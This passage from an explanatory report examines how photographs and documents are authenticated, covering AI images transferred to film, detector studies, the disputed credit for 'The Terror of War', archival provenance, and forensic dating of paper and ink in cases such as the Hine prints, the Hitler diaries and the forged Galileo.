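**Screen and printer patterns.** Screens and digital camera sensors both have regular grids of pixels. When a digital camera photographs a screen, the two grids interfere and produce wavy bands called moiré. Film grain is irregular, so photographing a screen on film should not produce moiré this way, although the screen's own grid may still appear. If a 4K screen, 2,160 pixels high, fills the 24-millimetre height of a 35 mm frame, each pixel covers about 0.011 millimetres of film. A sharp lens and fine-grained film might record a pattern that small, but coarse grain or a slight error in focus could hide it. Goodman-Wilson used a fast film, which tends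 to have coarse grain. Recorders and instant printers can leave regular lines or dots, and a rephotographed print may show ink dots or paper texture. A regular pattern is strong evidence of a transfer, but the lack of a pattern is only weak evidence against one.

Uniform sharpness is only weak evidence that a negative was made by photographing a screen or print. Every part of a screen or print is at nearly the same distance from the camera, while real scenes have depth, so a lens usually renders some parts of them more sharply than others. But a generated picture can already include a blurred background, and a genuine photograph of distant hills may be sharp throughout. A second frame taken from one step to the side is more useful because it allows the stereo test used on the Oswald photographs. A forger would have to generate a matching second view to pass that test.

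A reduced tonal range can suggest that a negative was copied from a screen or print, since neither can reproduce the full range of brightness in a sunlit scene. But poor exposure causes the same loss of detail in genuine negatives. The original plate of the Cottingley gnome, for instance, was badly underexposed.

When someone photographs a film print on film, the new grain lies on top of the old. This doubled grain can expose a traditional darkroom composite. But a generated picture has no silver grain, so a negative made from it shows only one layer, as a genuine negative does, unless the software has imitated grain.

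A single sheet from a film recorder has no neighbouring frames, which is a reason to question a photographer who claims to have used a 35 mm camera, but many honest photographers use sheet film or cut up their rolls. Recorder output also lacks the marks a camera leaves at the edge of the frame, but rephotographing the picture with the same camera reproduces them, as the test copy of the Oswald print showed.

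### Tests of detection software

Published tests of rephotographing detection use digital cameras, and some methods do very well on them. In *Mitigating S-RAHA*, Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop people from photographing private pictures on another person's phone and sharing them. They collected 1,500 ordinary smartphone photographs and 1,500 photographs of screens, and trained a program to look for moiré, softened edges and similar traces. On 450 test images, it missed 0.89% of the rephotographed pictures and wrongly flagged 1.78% of the ordinary ones.

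Those rates give a likelihood ratio of about 110 for an image that passes, but the figure is based on only two misses. Both involved high-quality screens photographed almost straight on, in room light that matched the screen's brightness. A careful forger would choose those conditions. The researchers took their pictures at angles of 15 to 45 degrees, and they had not yet validated the program on printed photographs or more advanced cameras.

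Detectors that score well also tend to do worse on unfamiliar material. *Receipt Replay OOD* (Vinogradov, 2026) trained three detectors on pictures of identity documents, then tested them on 497 direct photographs of shop receipts and 804 photographs of receipts on screens. On the documents, the detectors had an 87% to 90% chance of ranking a random screen picture as more suspicious than a random direct one. On the receipts, their chances were 82%, 65% and 48%, compared with 50% for guessing.

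Older research shows the same problem. *Learning Feature Disentanglement and Dynamic Fusion for Recaptured Image Forensic* (2022) reports a detector that found 95.3% of rephotographed images in its creators' own collection of 150,000 pictures. *Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer* (2024) compares three public collections and finds that two resemble each other but differ from the third, so a detector trained on one kind has difficulty with the other.

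Software that misses the rephotographing might still recognise that the original picture was AI-generated. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested this with 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images. They printed the images or displayed them on screens and projectors, then scanned or photographed the results. Of 17 specialised detectors, 16 caught fewer AI images afterwards. The table shows three of these detectors, a general AI model that is no longer current, and human volunteers. The ratios, calculated from the published accuracy figures, are for a verdict of "real".

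| Judge | AI images caught before | AI images caught after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB, best detector overall | 93.5% | 64.3% | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 76.0% | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 2.3% | 52 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 69.2% | 25 | 2.5 |
| Volunteers, everyday scenes | 64.9% | 42.0% | 2.3 | 1.4 |

SAFE had been the best at catching AI images but became useless after the transfer. AIDE changed least, probably because it relies partly on what a picture shows and not only on fine texture. Its ratio of 3.5 was the highest of the 17 detectors after the transfer, which would raise even odds to only 78% confidence that a picture is real. A verdict of "AI" can still be informative, though. DRCT-ConvB gave that verdict to 64.3% of the transferred AI images and only 3.8% of the real ones, making it about 17 times as likely for an AI image as for a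 real one.

Volunteers in the everyday group improved quickly with practice, catching 63.2% of the transferred AI images after seeing a few labelled examples. The detection rate for volunteers who judged pictures of wars, disasters and similar events rose only from 29.2% to 38.4%.

Newer software has recovered some of the loss. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) describes tests on the same collection with simple classifiers added to large, general-purpose vision models. The best caught 71.9% of the transferred AI images, compared with 7% to 30% for four specialised detectors, but it also labelled about a fifth of the real images as AI. Its ratio for a "real" verdict was therefore 2.8, only slightly better than DRCT-ConvB's.

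Printing also makes it harder to detect face morphs, which are blends of two people's portraits that both may be able to use on one passport. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) reports that the average error rate of eight morph detectors rose from 11% to about 42% after the images were printed and scanned. The morphs still fooled face-recognition systems.

None of these tests used film. The published research does not appear to include a blind test in which examiners receive genuine negatives and AI images transferred to film without knowing which are which. The digital results may not predict what such a test would find. Software can examine a negative only after someone scans it, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the field, describes how each return to digital form changes the signal again. But human examiners can inspect the film itself, which no detector in these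 studies could do.

### The dispute over film's authenticity

Goodman-Wilson made his negatives to attack the idea that film is inherently authentic. He quotes the photographer Simon King, who argues that a negative always exists alongside the other images on its roll and that anyone can compare it with a print. Another writer, Joseph Tan, holds that events in a photograph must have existed somewhere at some time. Goodman-Wilson replies that if his festival pictures are inauthentic, film has no special power to guarantee authenticity, and if they are authentic, the word describes only the equipment, not whether the event took place. He concludes that people who treat film as the gold standard "will be easily duped".

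Goodman-Wilson's pictures are a clear counterexample to Tan's claim, since the festival scenes never existed. They are weaker evidence against King's claim, because Goodman-Wilson told his readers what he had done and does not report that anyone examined the negatives or questioned him about the event. One picture also includes a sardine sandwich that he admits looks nothing like a real one.

A participant in the Photrio discussion *Photography AI as art* accepted that a film recorder can produce a negative that "looks just like a regular negative", but suggested that the physical chain from scene to film breaks once the picture becomes data. This is a reasonable definition of an original photograph, but an examiner who has only the negative can't apply it because they can't see whether the chain was broken.

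Others in the discussion defended film because altering it convincingly used to take skill, talent and time. Film still makes forgery more expensive, especially in bulk. At $30 each, a thousand generated pictures on 35 mm negatives would cost $30,000. Photographing them from a television would take 28 rolls of film and many hours of work. This would discourage someone who sends fake pictures of spoiled fruit to dozens of shops, but it would do little to deter someone who needs only one picture to win a lawsuit or ruin a politician.

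The greater obstacle for that kind of forger is the amount of supporting evidence an opponent can ask for. A photographer who offers a negative of a street festival may have to produce the rest of the roll and the camera, and name somebody who was there.

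## How news organisations use negatives, original files and reporters on the scene

News organisations check a disputed picture against the original negative or camera file, the frames shot just before and after it, and the accounts of people who were there. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, had some evidence of each kind when a documentary challenged the credit for its most famous photograph of the Vietnam War. Its journalists spent almost a year investigating but could not establish who took the picture.

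### The dispute over "The Terror of War"

On 8 June 1972 a South Vietnamese aircraft mistakenly dropped napalm on soldiers and civilians near the village of Trang Bang. A photograph of nine-year-old Kim Phuc running from the attack, naked and badly burned, appeared around the world. AP credited it to Nick Ut, a 21-year-old staff photographer, and it won a Pulitzer Prize and the World Press Photo of the Year award.

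*The Stringer*, a documentary by the VII Foundation, a photojournalism organisation, premiered in January 2025. It argues that a Vietnamese freelancer, Nguyen Thanh Nghe, took the picture and sold it to AP for $20. Its main witness, Carl Robinson, was the photo editor on duty in AP's Saigon office that day. He says his chief, Horst Faas, who died in 2012, told him to credit Ut. But in letters from Saigon, Robinson had repeatedly named Ut as the photographer.

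Nobody in the dispute doubts that the scene took place. Two television crews filmed the same children on the same road, and other photographers took pictures of them moments before and after. The evidence for the picture's date, integrity and truth is therefore strong. Only its origin is in question, even though AP had the negative throughout.

### What AP learned from the negatives

The Associated Press' *Investigating claims around 'The Terror of War' photograph* (2025) describes how AP found 84 negatives from Trang Bang in its archive and sorted them by the shape of the frame corners and the marks each camera had left along the edges. The negatives came from four cameras. The famous frame and the one after it were the only two left from their roll.

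Missing frames were normal because the Saigon office sent published negatives to New York, usually with the neighbouring frame attached, and returned the rest to the photographer or threw them away. A second roll from that day also survives as just two frames. But the loss removed the best evidence of who took the photograph, since earlier frames on the roll might have shown a place where other people's pictures put Ut, or a place where he could not have been.

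AP staff then rescanned about 1,000 other negatives by hand and found none whose marks matched the famous frame. This is only weak evidence against Ut, because the marks often changed when a photographer reloaded the camera or worked in different surroundings, and AP has only some of the pictures Ut took in Vietnam. The Australian police laboratory in the Olympus case had far better material.

Ut had said for decades that he took the picture with a Leica M2. AP borrowed the Leica he had lent to the Newseum, a former museum of journalism in Washington, and shot three rolls of film with it, but the frames did not match. Nobody knew how owners had stored or repaired the camera over 50 years, and Ut now suggested that it was only the same model as the one he had used. World Press Photo (2025), which also investigated, found that Leicas displayed as his in London and Washington had different serial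 numbers; the cameras had been identified by their labels rather than by a chain of custody.

The investigators next tested more than a dozen cameras with dozens of rolls of film to look for differences between brands. Corner shape was an unreliable guide because it varied among older Leicas, and the corners from some Nikons resembled those from some Pentaxes. In March 2025 they began measuring the whole frame instead. A 35 mm camera makes a picture of roughly 36 by 24 millimetres, but the opening differs between brands by fractions of a millimetre, and Leica pictures are generally a little wider. The famous frame was too narrow for a typical Leica.

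AP concluded that the camera was probably a Pentax and probably not a Leica. AP warned that the analysis was less precise than a forensic examination, partly because it compared new film shot in very old cameras with film exposed in 1972.

### Whose camera was it?

Nghe says he used a Pentax, and a photograph from the road shows him with a camera that resembles one. Ut had always said he carried two Leicas and two Nikons. When AP questioned him in April 2025, he said he had also carried a Pentax that belonged to his brother, an AP photographer killed in 1965, and that he had said the picture was taken with a Leica because Faas told him it was. His brother's widow confirmed that she gave Ut a Pentax and that he wore it for luck. AP also found negatives credited to Ut from elsewhere in Vietnam that appeared to have been shot with a Pentax, but only a few.

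The camera evidence favours Nghe, but how strongly depends on Ut's habits. If Nghe always used a Pentax, and Ut took one picture in five with either a Pentax or a Nikon that left a similar frame, the camera evidence would be five times as likely if Nghe took the famous picture than if Ut did. Someone who started at nine to one in favour of Ut, because of the original credit and the witnesses, would still favour him by nine to five, a 64% chance, while someone who started at even odds would give Ut a 17% chance. The one-in-five figure is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out every other photographer on the road.

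Notches in the film frames were another clue. Some photographers filed small nicks into the opening behind the lens, which left notches on each frame so that editors could recognise their film. Two frames from Trang Bang have three notches each, and World Press Photo could attribute them to Ut because other people's pictures show him standing where they were taken. The famous frame has no notches, so it came from a different camera, but Ut carried several and could still have taken it.

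### Where the photographers stood

The makers of *The Stringer* commissioned a reconstruction from INDEX, a research group in Paris. INDEX used footage from the British broadcaster ITN that shows a blurred figure, probably Ut, far down the road shortly after the famous picture was taken. INDEX put him about 60 metres from the ITN camera and considered it highly unlikely that he could have taken the picture and then reached that spot.

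AP built its own 3D model and got a range of 28.8 to 48 metres. It then added the distance from the ITN camera to the place where the photographer took the second frame, which gave 32.8 to 56 metres, with an error of 20% either way. The range is wide because the ITN camera had a zoom lens and the flat road had few objects of known size. AP estimated that Ut had at least nine to 13 seconds to cover the distance.

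These figures give a wide range of speeds, from about 2 metres per second, a gentle jog, for the shortest distance and longer time, to about 7.5 metres per second for the longest distance and shorter time. The higher speed is a hard sprint for a man carrying several cameras and a bag. Ut also had to turn round, since the figure is walking back towards the children. He told AP that he had run ahead to photograph them with a long lens, and returned when they stopped. Other pictures he took that day suggest that he liked such shots.

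Two finds changed AP's reconstruction. The photographer David Burnett let AP see unpublished negatives, one of which shows Ut at a line of barbed wire, turned towards the children as they crossed a cemetery before reaching the road. He was therefore further forward than earlier evidence had suggested. The other find was a three-second clip by the American broadcaster NBC, filmed just after the second frame. It shows a military photographer, Huynh Cong Phuc, raising his camera very close to the right spot, with neither Ut nor Nghe visible. The film, which had presented Nghe as the only person in position, did not include this clip in its reconstruction.

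| Photographer | Camera | Position | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Ut | Named Leicas and Nikons; sometimes used a Pentax in Vietnam | At the barbed wire before the picture; probably far down the road after it | Credited at the time; supported by most of AP's witnesses |
| Nguyen Thanh Nghe | Says he used a Pentax | On the road after the picture, some distance from the spot | His own account and Robinson's |
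| Huynh Cong Phuc | Unknown | Near the spot just after the picture | None of AP's witnesses on the road named him |

### Opposite decisions on the same evidence

AP kept Ut's credit. Its standards allow it to remove a challenged credit only if "definitive evidence" shows that the named person did not take the photograph. AP found that Ut could have taken the picture, that nobody had proved Nghe did, and that the truth might never be known.

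AP also gave weight to witnesses. It interviewed people who had been on the road and in the office. Apart from Nghe, none of those on the road questioned Ut's authorship. Burnett remembered Ut coming out of the darkroom with a wet print of the picture. Nghe said AP had given him a print but his wife tore it up, and that he had given away or left behind his other negatives. He never saw AP develop his film, so he might have sold AP a similar picture.

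World Press Photo examined the material between January and May 2025 and prioritised pictures and film over memories. It concluded that Ut was "highly unlikely" to be the photographer and suspended the attribution. It did not credit Nghe instead, because Huynh Cong Phuc was also a plausible candidate. It said that the photograph is undisputed and that its award stands.

The two organisations agree on most of the facts but differ on what to do when the facts are inconclusive. AP treats the 1972 credit as valid until someone disproves it, while World Press Photo withdraws a credit when the doubt becomes too great. AP's rule gives some protection to dead colleagues who cannot answer an accusation, but it would also protect a false credit if the evidence against it had been thrown away.

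World Press Photo distrusts what witnesses remember after 50 years, yet it counts the Pentax as evidence against Ut largely because he remembered carrying other cameras. It also treats his calm appearance in the ITN footage as a sign that he had not just run back, but the figure is too small and grainy to judge this reliably.

A record of the film's arrival at the office would be better evidence than the negative. Robinson told AP that darkroom staff put a numbered sticker on each roll and a duplicate sticker in a school exercise book. If he is right, the book once linked the roll to a name, but AP does not list the book among the surviving material. The office secretary, Tu Pease, kept accounts of payments to freelances, but AP found no record of a sale by Nghe.

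### The court case and a possible further test

The documentary reached Netflix in November 2025, and Ut has since brought a criminal defamation case in France against Netflix and the VII Foundation. PetaPixel's *French Court Sets Date for Trial Between Nick Ut and Netflix* (2026) reports that the court in Tarascon will hear it in February and March 2027. The defendants will have to prove that their accusations are true, so if Ut wins, it may mean only that they could not prove them.

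Ut's lawyers filed their evidence in May 2026. According to PetaPixel's *Witnesses in Nick Ut’s Defamation Trial Against Netflix Include ‘Napalm Girl’ Herself* (2026), it consists largely of witness statements and an argument that the documentary's reconstruction is speculative. Pease now says she saw Ut hand the film to the darkroom technician. In her 2025 interview with AP, she recalled him returning excited about his pictures, but said she did not know what had happened in the photo room.

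The critic A. D. Coleman thinks the negatives could still decide the matter. In Photocritic International's *Thoughts on “The Stringer” (d)*, he urges AP to compare the famous frame with Ut's other Pentax negatives and suggests that AP deliberately avoided doing so. AP's report at least partly contradicts him, because the 1,000 rescanned negatives were Ut's own work from Vietnam, though it does not specify how many came from a Pentax.

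A failed match would also be weaker evidence against Ut than Coleman claims. He writes that Ut's authorship would be extremely unlikely if none of the Pentax negatives matched, but Ut inherited two Pentaxes, their marks could have changed between rolls, and many of his negatives are gone. A successful match would be far more informative because it would connect the famous frame to a camera Ut is known to have used, and nobody has suggested he lent it to Nghe.

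### What contests and agencies ask for

Photo contests try to verify entries before they award a prize. World Press Photo asks photographers who reach the later rounds for their original files. The most useful is the raw file, which stores the sensor's readings before the camera or an editor turns them into a finished picture. An examiner can compare the entry with the raw file to see whether anyone has added, removed or hidden something. Without a raw file, the frames shot just before and after can serve a similar purpose, and a photographer who used film can supply the negatives.

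These checks led World Press Photo to disqualify about a fifth of the entries that reached the second-to-last round of its 2015 contest, up from 8% the year before. It said photographers had removed small details or darkened areas so heavily that the content changed. The figures predate convincing image generators and cover only work that judges had already selected, so they are a poor guide to press photographs in general. The contest's recent rules also exclude generated pictures and AI enlargement tools that invent detail.

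A raw file can't show that a caption is false. Also in 2015, World Press Photo withdrew a prize from Giovanni Troilo for a series about the Belgian city of Charleroi, after it emerged that he had taken one of the pictures in Brussels. A raw file also doesn't rule out rephotographing, since a camera pointed at a screen produces a genuine raw file of the screen. Neighbouring frames make this kind of forgery harder, for the same reason that an uncut roll of film does.

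News agencies work under greater time pressure and do not all want the same type of file. In 2015 Reuters told its freelance photographers to stop sending pictures processed from raw files and to send the ones their cameras had produced, with only minor edits. This is quicker and leaves less room for manipulation, but an editor who later doubts a picture may still need the raw file, which is available only if someone kept it. AP has never kept everything its photographers shoot.

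### Verifying footage from other people

Much of the footage that newsrooms handle comes from strangers. Journalists usually start by finding the person who first posted it and asking for the original file, other footage from the same occasion, and an account of how they came to be there. Then they compare buildings, road signs and the horizon with maps, satellite images and older pictures. Shadows and weather can narrow down when the footage was shot. If the place is safe to reach, a reporter can go there, inspect any damage and speak to people who have no connection with the source.

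The Trang Bang inquiries used many of the same methods. Investigators located the temple, bridge and barbed wire on a satellite image from November 1972. AP then used puddles to locate the famous picture more precisely. In the first frame, Kim Phuc steps into a round puddle that runs into a straight line of water. The same shape appears in the second frame and in the NBC clip. This match established the order of all three and showed how close Huynh Cong Phuc had been.

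Matching images from two cameras can establish who took a picture. The ITN footage shows Ut walking up to the group around Kim Phuc with his camera raised, and AP has a frame of that moment from his side. The two confirm each other without any examination of the film's edges. No surviving footage shows the photographer taking the famous picture, so its authorship can't be confirmed this way.

Verification is faster when more independent material is available. For the Netanyahu coffee video, Reuters had the café's own posts. AP needed six months for a preliminary report on the Trang Bang photograph and several more for the full one. It tracked down the NBC clip in a French documentary, but two of the four rolls shot for the agency Visnews were missing from the archive. AP also never saw INDEX's full analysis. The filmmakers wanted AP to sign a confidentiality agreement before they shared their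 evidence, and AP refused because the agreement would have restricted its reporting.

The journalists' presence at the attack is excellent evidence that it took place, but much weaker evidence of who was holding which camera. World Press Photo identified 16 people who were present, most of them journalists. Ut and the *New York Times* correspondent Fox Butterfield both remembered Kim Phuc's grandmother coming down the road before the girl, but the pictures show the grandmother came after her. Burnett recalled Ut sprinting ahead of the other photographers, but World Press Photo believes the man in front was someone else with a similar build and clothes.

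### Keeping the context with the picture

An archive can reduce such disputes by recording how its items relate to each other while someone still remembers. In the 1990s, AP staff arranged Trang Bang negatives from at least three rolls on composite sheets for internal use. Two of the sheets later appeared online, where some people mistook them for contact sheets, which normally show the frames of a single roll. They asked why the frames did not match one camera, which a label identifying the sheets as composites would have explained.

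Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* describes an attempt to make such labels permanent. The photographer Christopher Morris has nearly 700,000 pictures from a 40-year career. He keeps many of them in filing cabinets, ready to load into a truck if a hurricane threatens. The project began with his coverage of the 1989 US invasion of Panama, particularly "Soldier Screaming", a picture of Sergeant Raymond Cabacar during a firefight.

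The team digitised 131 colour slides, along with contact sheets, press credentials and passport stamps, and recorded Morris describing the events. Software computed a hash of each file as it entered the system. The archivists then wrote statements about how the items were connected, for example that one file "is a contact sheet of" another, and digitally signed each statement. The database accepts new entries but does not let anyone overwrite earlier ones. Visitors see traffic-light indicators that show whether a file has changed, who signed it and when the team secured it. The files also carry Content Credentials.

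Someone who claims that "Soldier Screaming" was generated, or that it shows another war, also has to explain the surrounding frames, the travel documents and the photographer's account. But several of these come from Morris himself, so they are less independent than the café's posts. The military papers describing the actions that day for which Cabacar was approved for a medal are better corroboration because Morris did not write them.

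The system also protects a statement from changes without checking whether it is true. In Starling Lab's sample record, the photograph is dated 22 December 1989, while the signed timestamp is from November 2024. The signature can show that the archive made this claim by 2024 and has not changed it since, but not that the picture existed in 1989 or even that it is older than modern image generators. To check that, a sceptic would have to examine the slides or find the picture in an old printed magazine.

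Starling Lab says that separating the picture from its context breaks the cryptographic bond, which reveals the tampering. This works only for people who check the archive. A copy stripped of its data and posted on social media looks like any other picture, and its viewers have no reason to know that a contact sheet exists.

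## Dating and forging paper, ink and prints

An old print or magazine page can show that a picture existed before image generators did, but only if the paper and ink are as old as they look. Examiners can't reliably measure the age of a modern sheet directly. The chemist Werthmann, in *Zur Altersbestimmung von Papieren* ("On Dating Paper"), explains that radiocarbon dating is uncertain by more than 50 years and that no other direct method is reliable. Examiners instead identify the ingredients and look up when manufacturers began to use each one. The document can't be older than the newest of its original ingredients.

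### What paper and ink reveal

| Material | Ordinary use began |
|---|---|
| Ground wood pulp in paper | 1840s |
| Ballpoint ink | 1946 |
| Brightening dyes in photographic paper | 1950–55 |
| Polyester thread | 1953 |
| Ketene dimers, which make paper resist ink | Late 1950s |
| Correction fluid with an acrylic binder | About 1970 |

BAM, the West German materials-testing agency where Werthmann worked, once tested the label in a violin that someone had been offered as the work of Antonio Stradivari. Under a microscope, a tiny sample of the label showed fibres of ground wood, which nobody produced until a century after Stradivari died in 1737. The label was therefore false, and the violin probably was too, although a genuine instrument can carry a false label.

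BAM needed more tests for the orchestral parts of a supposed Schubert symphony, said to be copies from the late 19th century. The paper fibres and the sizing, which keeps ink from spreading, were consistent with that date. But all 12 bundles glowed under ultraviolet light, a sign of modern brightening dyes, and someone had covered mistakes with a type of correction fluid sold since about 1970. In six bundles, the first page was a photocopy, identifiable by scattered specks of toner, and someone had gone over the notes in ink.

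An examiner used thin-layer chromatography to identify that ink. In this method, a solvent rises up a coated plate and carries the dyes in an ink sample at different speeds, leaving a characteristic row of spots. The examiner compared the spots with those from 90 modern inks and found a good match with one that may have been on sale since about 1964. BAM concluded that the parts dated from the 1960s at the earliest. The finder then gave a new account of where the symphony had come from.

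Wear is much weaker evidence of age. Messier's talk to photography dealers, *A Methodology for Dating Photographs Relative to 1950* (2001), lists creases, yellowing and a print's general "look and feel" among the subjective signs that specialists use every day. A forger can produce most of them with rough handling, tea or heat.

### Why a failed test proves more than a passed one

Optical brighteners are dyes that make paper look whiter by absorbing ultraviolet light and giving off a bluish-white glow. In *Optical Brightening Agents in Photographic Paper* (2005), Messier, Baas and colleagues examined 1,804 dated samples of black-and-white photographic paper under an ultraviolet lamp. They found no brighteners in samples dated before 1950, but found them in 39% of samples from 1965 to 1979 and 81% of those from 1980 onwards.

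A supposed print from the 1930s that glows evenly is therefore almost certainly on later paper. The absence of a glow is only weak evidence that a print is genuine. If forgers chose paper at random from 1965 to 1979, 61% of their prints would not glow and so would pass the test. Even if every genuine print also passed, the likelihood ratio for a pass would be only 1 / 0.61, or about 1.6. For paper made since 1980, it would be about 5.

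A determined forger who chose paper without brighteners would do better than these figures suggest. Messier (2005) adds in *Notes on Dating Photographic Paper* that brighteners fade in light, and that colouring or certain chemicals can hide or destroy them.

A print can also occasionally fail the test when it shouldn't. Some brighteners dissolve in water, and Messier and colleagues found that samples washed together had contaminated one another. The contamination usually showed as patches and swirls. An examiner should therefore check whether the glow is even and whether the print has been washed since it was made.

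More tests make a forger's work harder, but each one can detect only the kinds of mistakes it was designed to detect. A forger who uses old paper, period ink and the right printing method may leave no anachronism.

### The Lewis Hine prints

Lewis Hine, who photographed child labourers and the builders of the Empire State Building, died in 1940. By the 1990s, collectors paid much more for prints he had made himself than for later prints from the same negatives. In 1999 Michael Mattis, a physicist and collector, asked the Boston conservator Paul Messier to date some of his Hine prints objectively. Messier admits he had no method for doing this and had to develop one.

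Many of the prints glowed under ultraviolet light. Messier then took fibre samples, each about half the size of a pinhead, and sent them to the paper analyst Walter Rantanen, who compared them with hundreds of dated prints. Many contained hardwood pulp made by the kraft process, a chemical treatment of wood. Messier dated the first use of this pulp in photographic paper to the late 1950s in a 2001 talk and to the 1970s in a 2005 paper, both well after Hine's death. Many prints also had only the word "Agfa" on the back, whereas until the late 1950s the manufacturer had printed a brand name after it, as in "Agfa Brovira".

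The Art Newspaper's *Lewis Hine prints under scrutiny* (2000) reported that some of the prints were on paper dating from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and that dealers had traced more than 250 doubtful prints. The negatives and scenes were genuine, but there were false claims about who had made the prints and when.

A late print is not a forgery if the seller describes it honestly. In an interview included in *Materials Obtained for the Lewis Hine Investigation* (2021), Mattis says a print at auction convinced him that someone intended to deceive buyers. The print glowed, so it was made at least 15 years after Hine's death, yet it seemed to carry his signature.

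Most or all of the suspect prints came from Walter Rosenblum, a respected photographer who had administered Hine's archive. He said through his lawyer that he had acquired his Hine prints in good faith. In 2001 he and six dealers reached a settlement that set up a fund of about $1 million to repay buyers. According to a *New York Times* report from that year, reproduced in the same collection, it was unresolved whether he had taken part unwittingly.

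Buyers had relied on an eminent source and on stamps and signatures that came with the prints, none of which was independent of the seller. The suspect prints had visible warning signs. According to Winterthur's *“Vintage” Photographs*, a museum's account of the case, Hine rarely signed his prints, and when he did sign one for an exhibition, he signed the front. The suspect prints were signed on the back, and many had dirty, scraped backs but pristine picture surfaces. Mattis says that Rosenblum's name had been a selling point but became a liability once the auction houses and galleries knew.

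A more careful forger could have used paper from Hine's lifetime. Mattis considers this nearly impossible because photographic paper expires unless kept frozen. But Messier cites experiments by Jens Gold, who showed that a patient and skilled printer can get acceptable results from very old stock. One of Gold's prints was a portrait of Greta Garbo on paper that had expired in 1944. Paper tests would not expose such a print, because they date the paper's manufacture, not the printing.

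Messier's answer is to catalogue the papers each photographer used with each negative. A forger would then need paper of the right brand, finish and year, not just old paper.

### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983 the West German magazine *Stern* announced that its reporter Gerd Heidemann had found Adolf Hitler's diaries. It had paid 9.3 million marks for the 60 volumes, which Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged. *Stern* had commissioned tests a year earlier. *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* is a first-hand account of those tests by Henke, the archivist responsible for Nazi party records at West Germany's Federal Archives.

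1. April 1982: *Stern* journalists showed Henke loose sheets that appeared to be in Hitler's handwriting, but did not mention diaries.
2. May 1982: handwriting examiners at a state police office compared four documents with known samples and concluded that the writing seemed to be Hitler's. An American and a Swiss expert agreed.
3. July 1982: nine documents went to the federal criminal police for tests of paper and ink.
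4. 28 March 1983: the federal examiner told Heidemann and Henke that at least one sheet might contain brighteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime. He wanted a paper chemist's opinion before deciding.
5. 22 April 1983: *Stern* announced the diaries without waiting for the result.

Handwriting examiners compare the shapes, proportions, slant and joins of letters with writing of known origin, so their conclusions depend on the samples they receive. DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* reports that Kujau had also written some of the comparison samples. Henke says the state police received genuine Hitler autographs from the archives. Both accounts can be true, because *Stern* also supplied samples.

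Mixing the forger's work into the comparison samples could turn a match into evidence of forgery. A disputed page should match a sample secretly written by Kujau if he also wrote the page, but probably not if Hitler did. The likelihood ratio for authenticity over forgery, given a match, is then below 1, yet the examiner will report the match as evidence of authenticity. A chain of custody would have been as important for the comparison samples as for the diaries.

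After the announcement *Stern* let Henke choose three complete volumes. BAM tested volumes for 1934, 1941 and 1943 and was allowed to take only tiny samples. Several materials passed. The fibres in the paper and in the red seal cord could not be dated, and the mineral fillers were normal for the period. The rest of the results were much worse for *Stern*:

- Writing paper: it glowed weakly in the 1934 volume and strongly in the other two. Mills did not add brighteners to paper on an industrial scale until after 1945.
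- Cover boards: those of 1934 and 1941 contained semi-chemical wood pulp, which German industry began to produce in the mid to late 1950s.
- Sewing thread: all three volumes had thread of Perlon, a kind of nylon first patented in Germany in 1938.
- Binding gauze: the 1941 volume contained polyester, which went into production in 1953.

According to Werthmann, the polyester was conclusive, but the Perlon thread was less so. The thread ruled out a date of 1934, but its presence in the later volumes was only improbable, because a small German plant had started making fine Perlon in 1940.

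Henke and a colleague checked the text separately so that neither would influence the other. They found a reference to a law that had never been issued, and many passages copied from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, including its mistakes. In one entry a general congratulates Hitler on 50 years in the army, but Hitler was 48 at the time and had actually congratulated the general.

The Federal Archives announced the forgery on 6 May 1983, two weeks after *Stern* had announced the diaries. Henke says any historian who knew the period could have exposed them, but *Stern* had kept its own historians out. Before announcing the diaries, it had also given the archives and the forensic examiners only loose sheets, so they could not check the binding or the story in the volumes.

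### The forged Galileo

*Sidereus Nuncius*, published in Venice in 1610, describes what Galileo saw through his telescope. In 2005 the New York booksellers Martayan Lan bought a copy from an Italian dealer, Marino Massimo De Caro. It had an inscription in Galileo's name, the stamp of a prince who knew him, and ink drawings of the moon where other copies have etchings.

The art historian Horst Bredekamp argued in 2007 that Galileo had made the drawings. He assembled a team of specialists, whose two-volume study appeared in 2011. In a third volume, Bredekamp and his colleagues (2014) describe how much evidence had seemed to support the attribution. The watermarks closely matched those in other copies, and tests of the ink and paper found nothing modern. The vellum cover was old, as were the other works bound with the book.

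The book also contained more printing errors than any other copy the team examined. Paul Needham, a specialist in early printing, interpreted it as a set of proofs, printed before the workmen corrected the type. Under that interpretation, the errors were evidence of authenticity. But a forger working from a copy would also introduce errors, so they did little to distinguish a proof from a fake.

In May 2012 a Munich auction house withdrew two Galileo books amid doubts about their ownership. The historian Nick Wilding told Needham of rumours that they came from De Caro, who was under investigation for looting the library he directed in Naples. Wilding compared copies and found repeated accidental details that a genuine proof could not have had. Needham checked his observations, added his own and concluded that the book was modern.

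The team examined it again in Berlin that October, beside a genuine copy from Graz. This time they tested the fibres and found that the paper was modern. They had left this test, the one most likely to prove them wrong, out of the first study because nobody disputed the paper's age, even though they were supposed to be testing that belief.

De Caro later admitted the forgery, but Bredekamp and his colleagues note that his account of the method is incomplete and partly contradicts their findings. They had deliberately studied the object and not its circumstances, so their assessment left out the dealer's history. About three years before the exposure, a New York bookseller had described De Caro to Needham as a somewhat dubious figure, but Needham had not written down the name.

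According to the second investigation, a better forger could pulp genuine old paper and form it into new sheets with the correct watermark, which would probably pass every known test of the material. But a careless choice of paper can still expose an otherwise persuasive forgery. Wilding later examined a manuscript in Michigan that Galileo had supposedly written in 1610. Its watermark matched one in documents from 1790, according to Georgia State University's *The Document Detective*.

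### Paper as its own fingerprint

Chemical tests identify a type of paper but not a particular sheet. Messier reports that the barium and strontium in the white coating of photographic paper are consistent across all sheets tested from one package, so a forgery made on a leftover sheet from the same package would match the original. The surface fibres, however, settle differently on every sheet.

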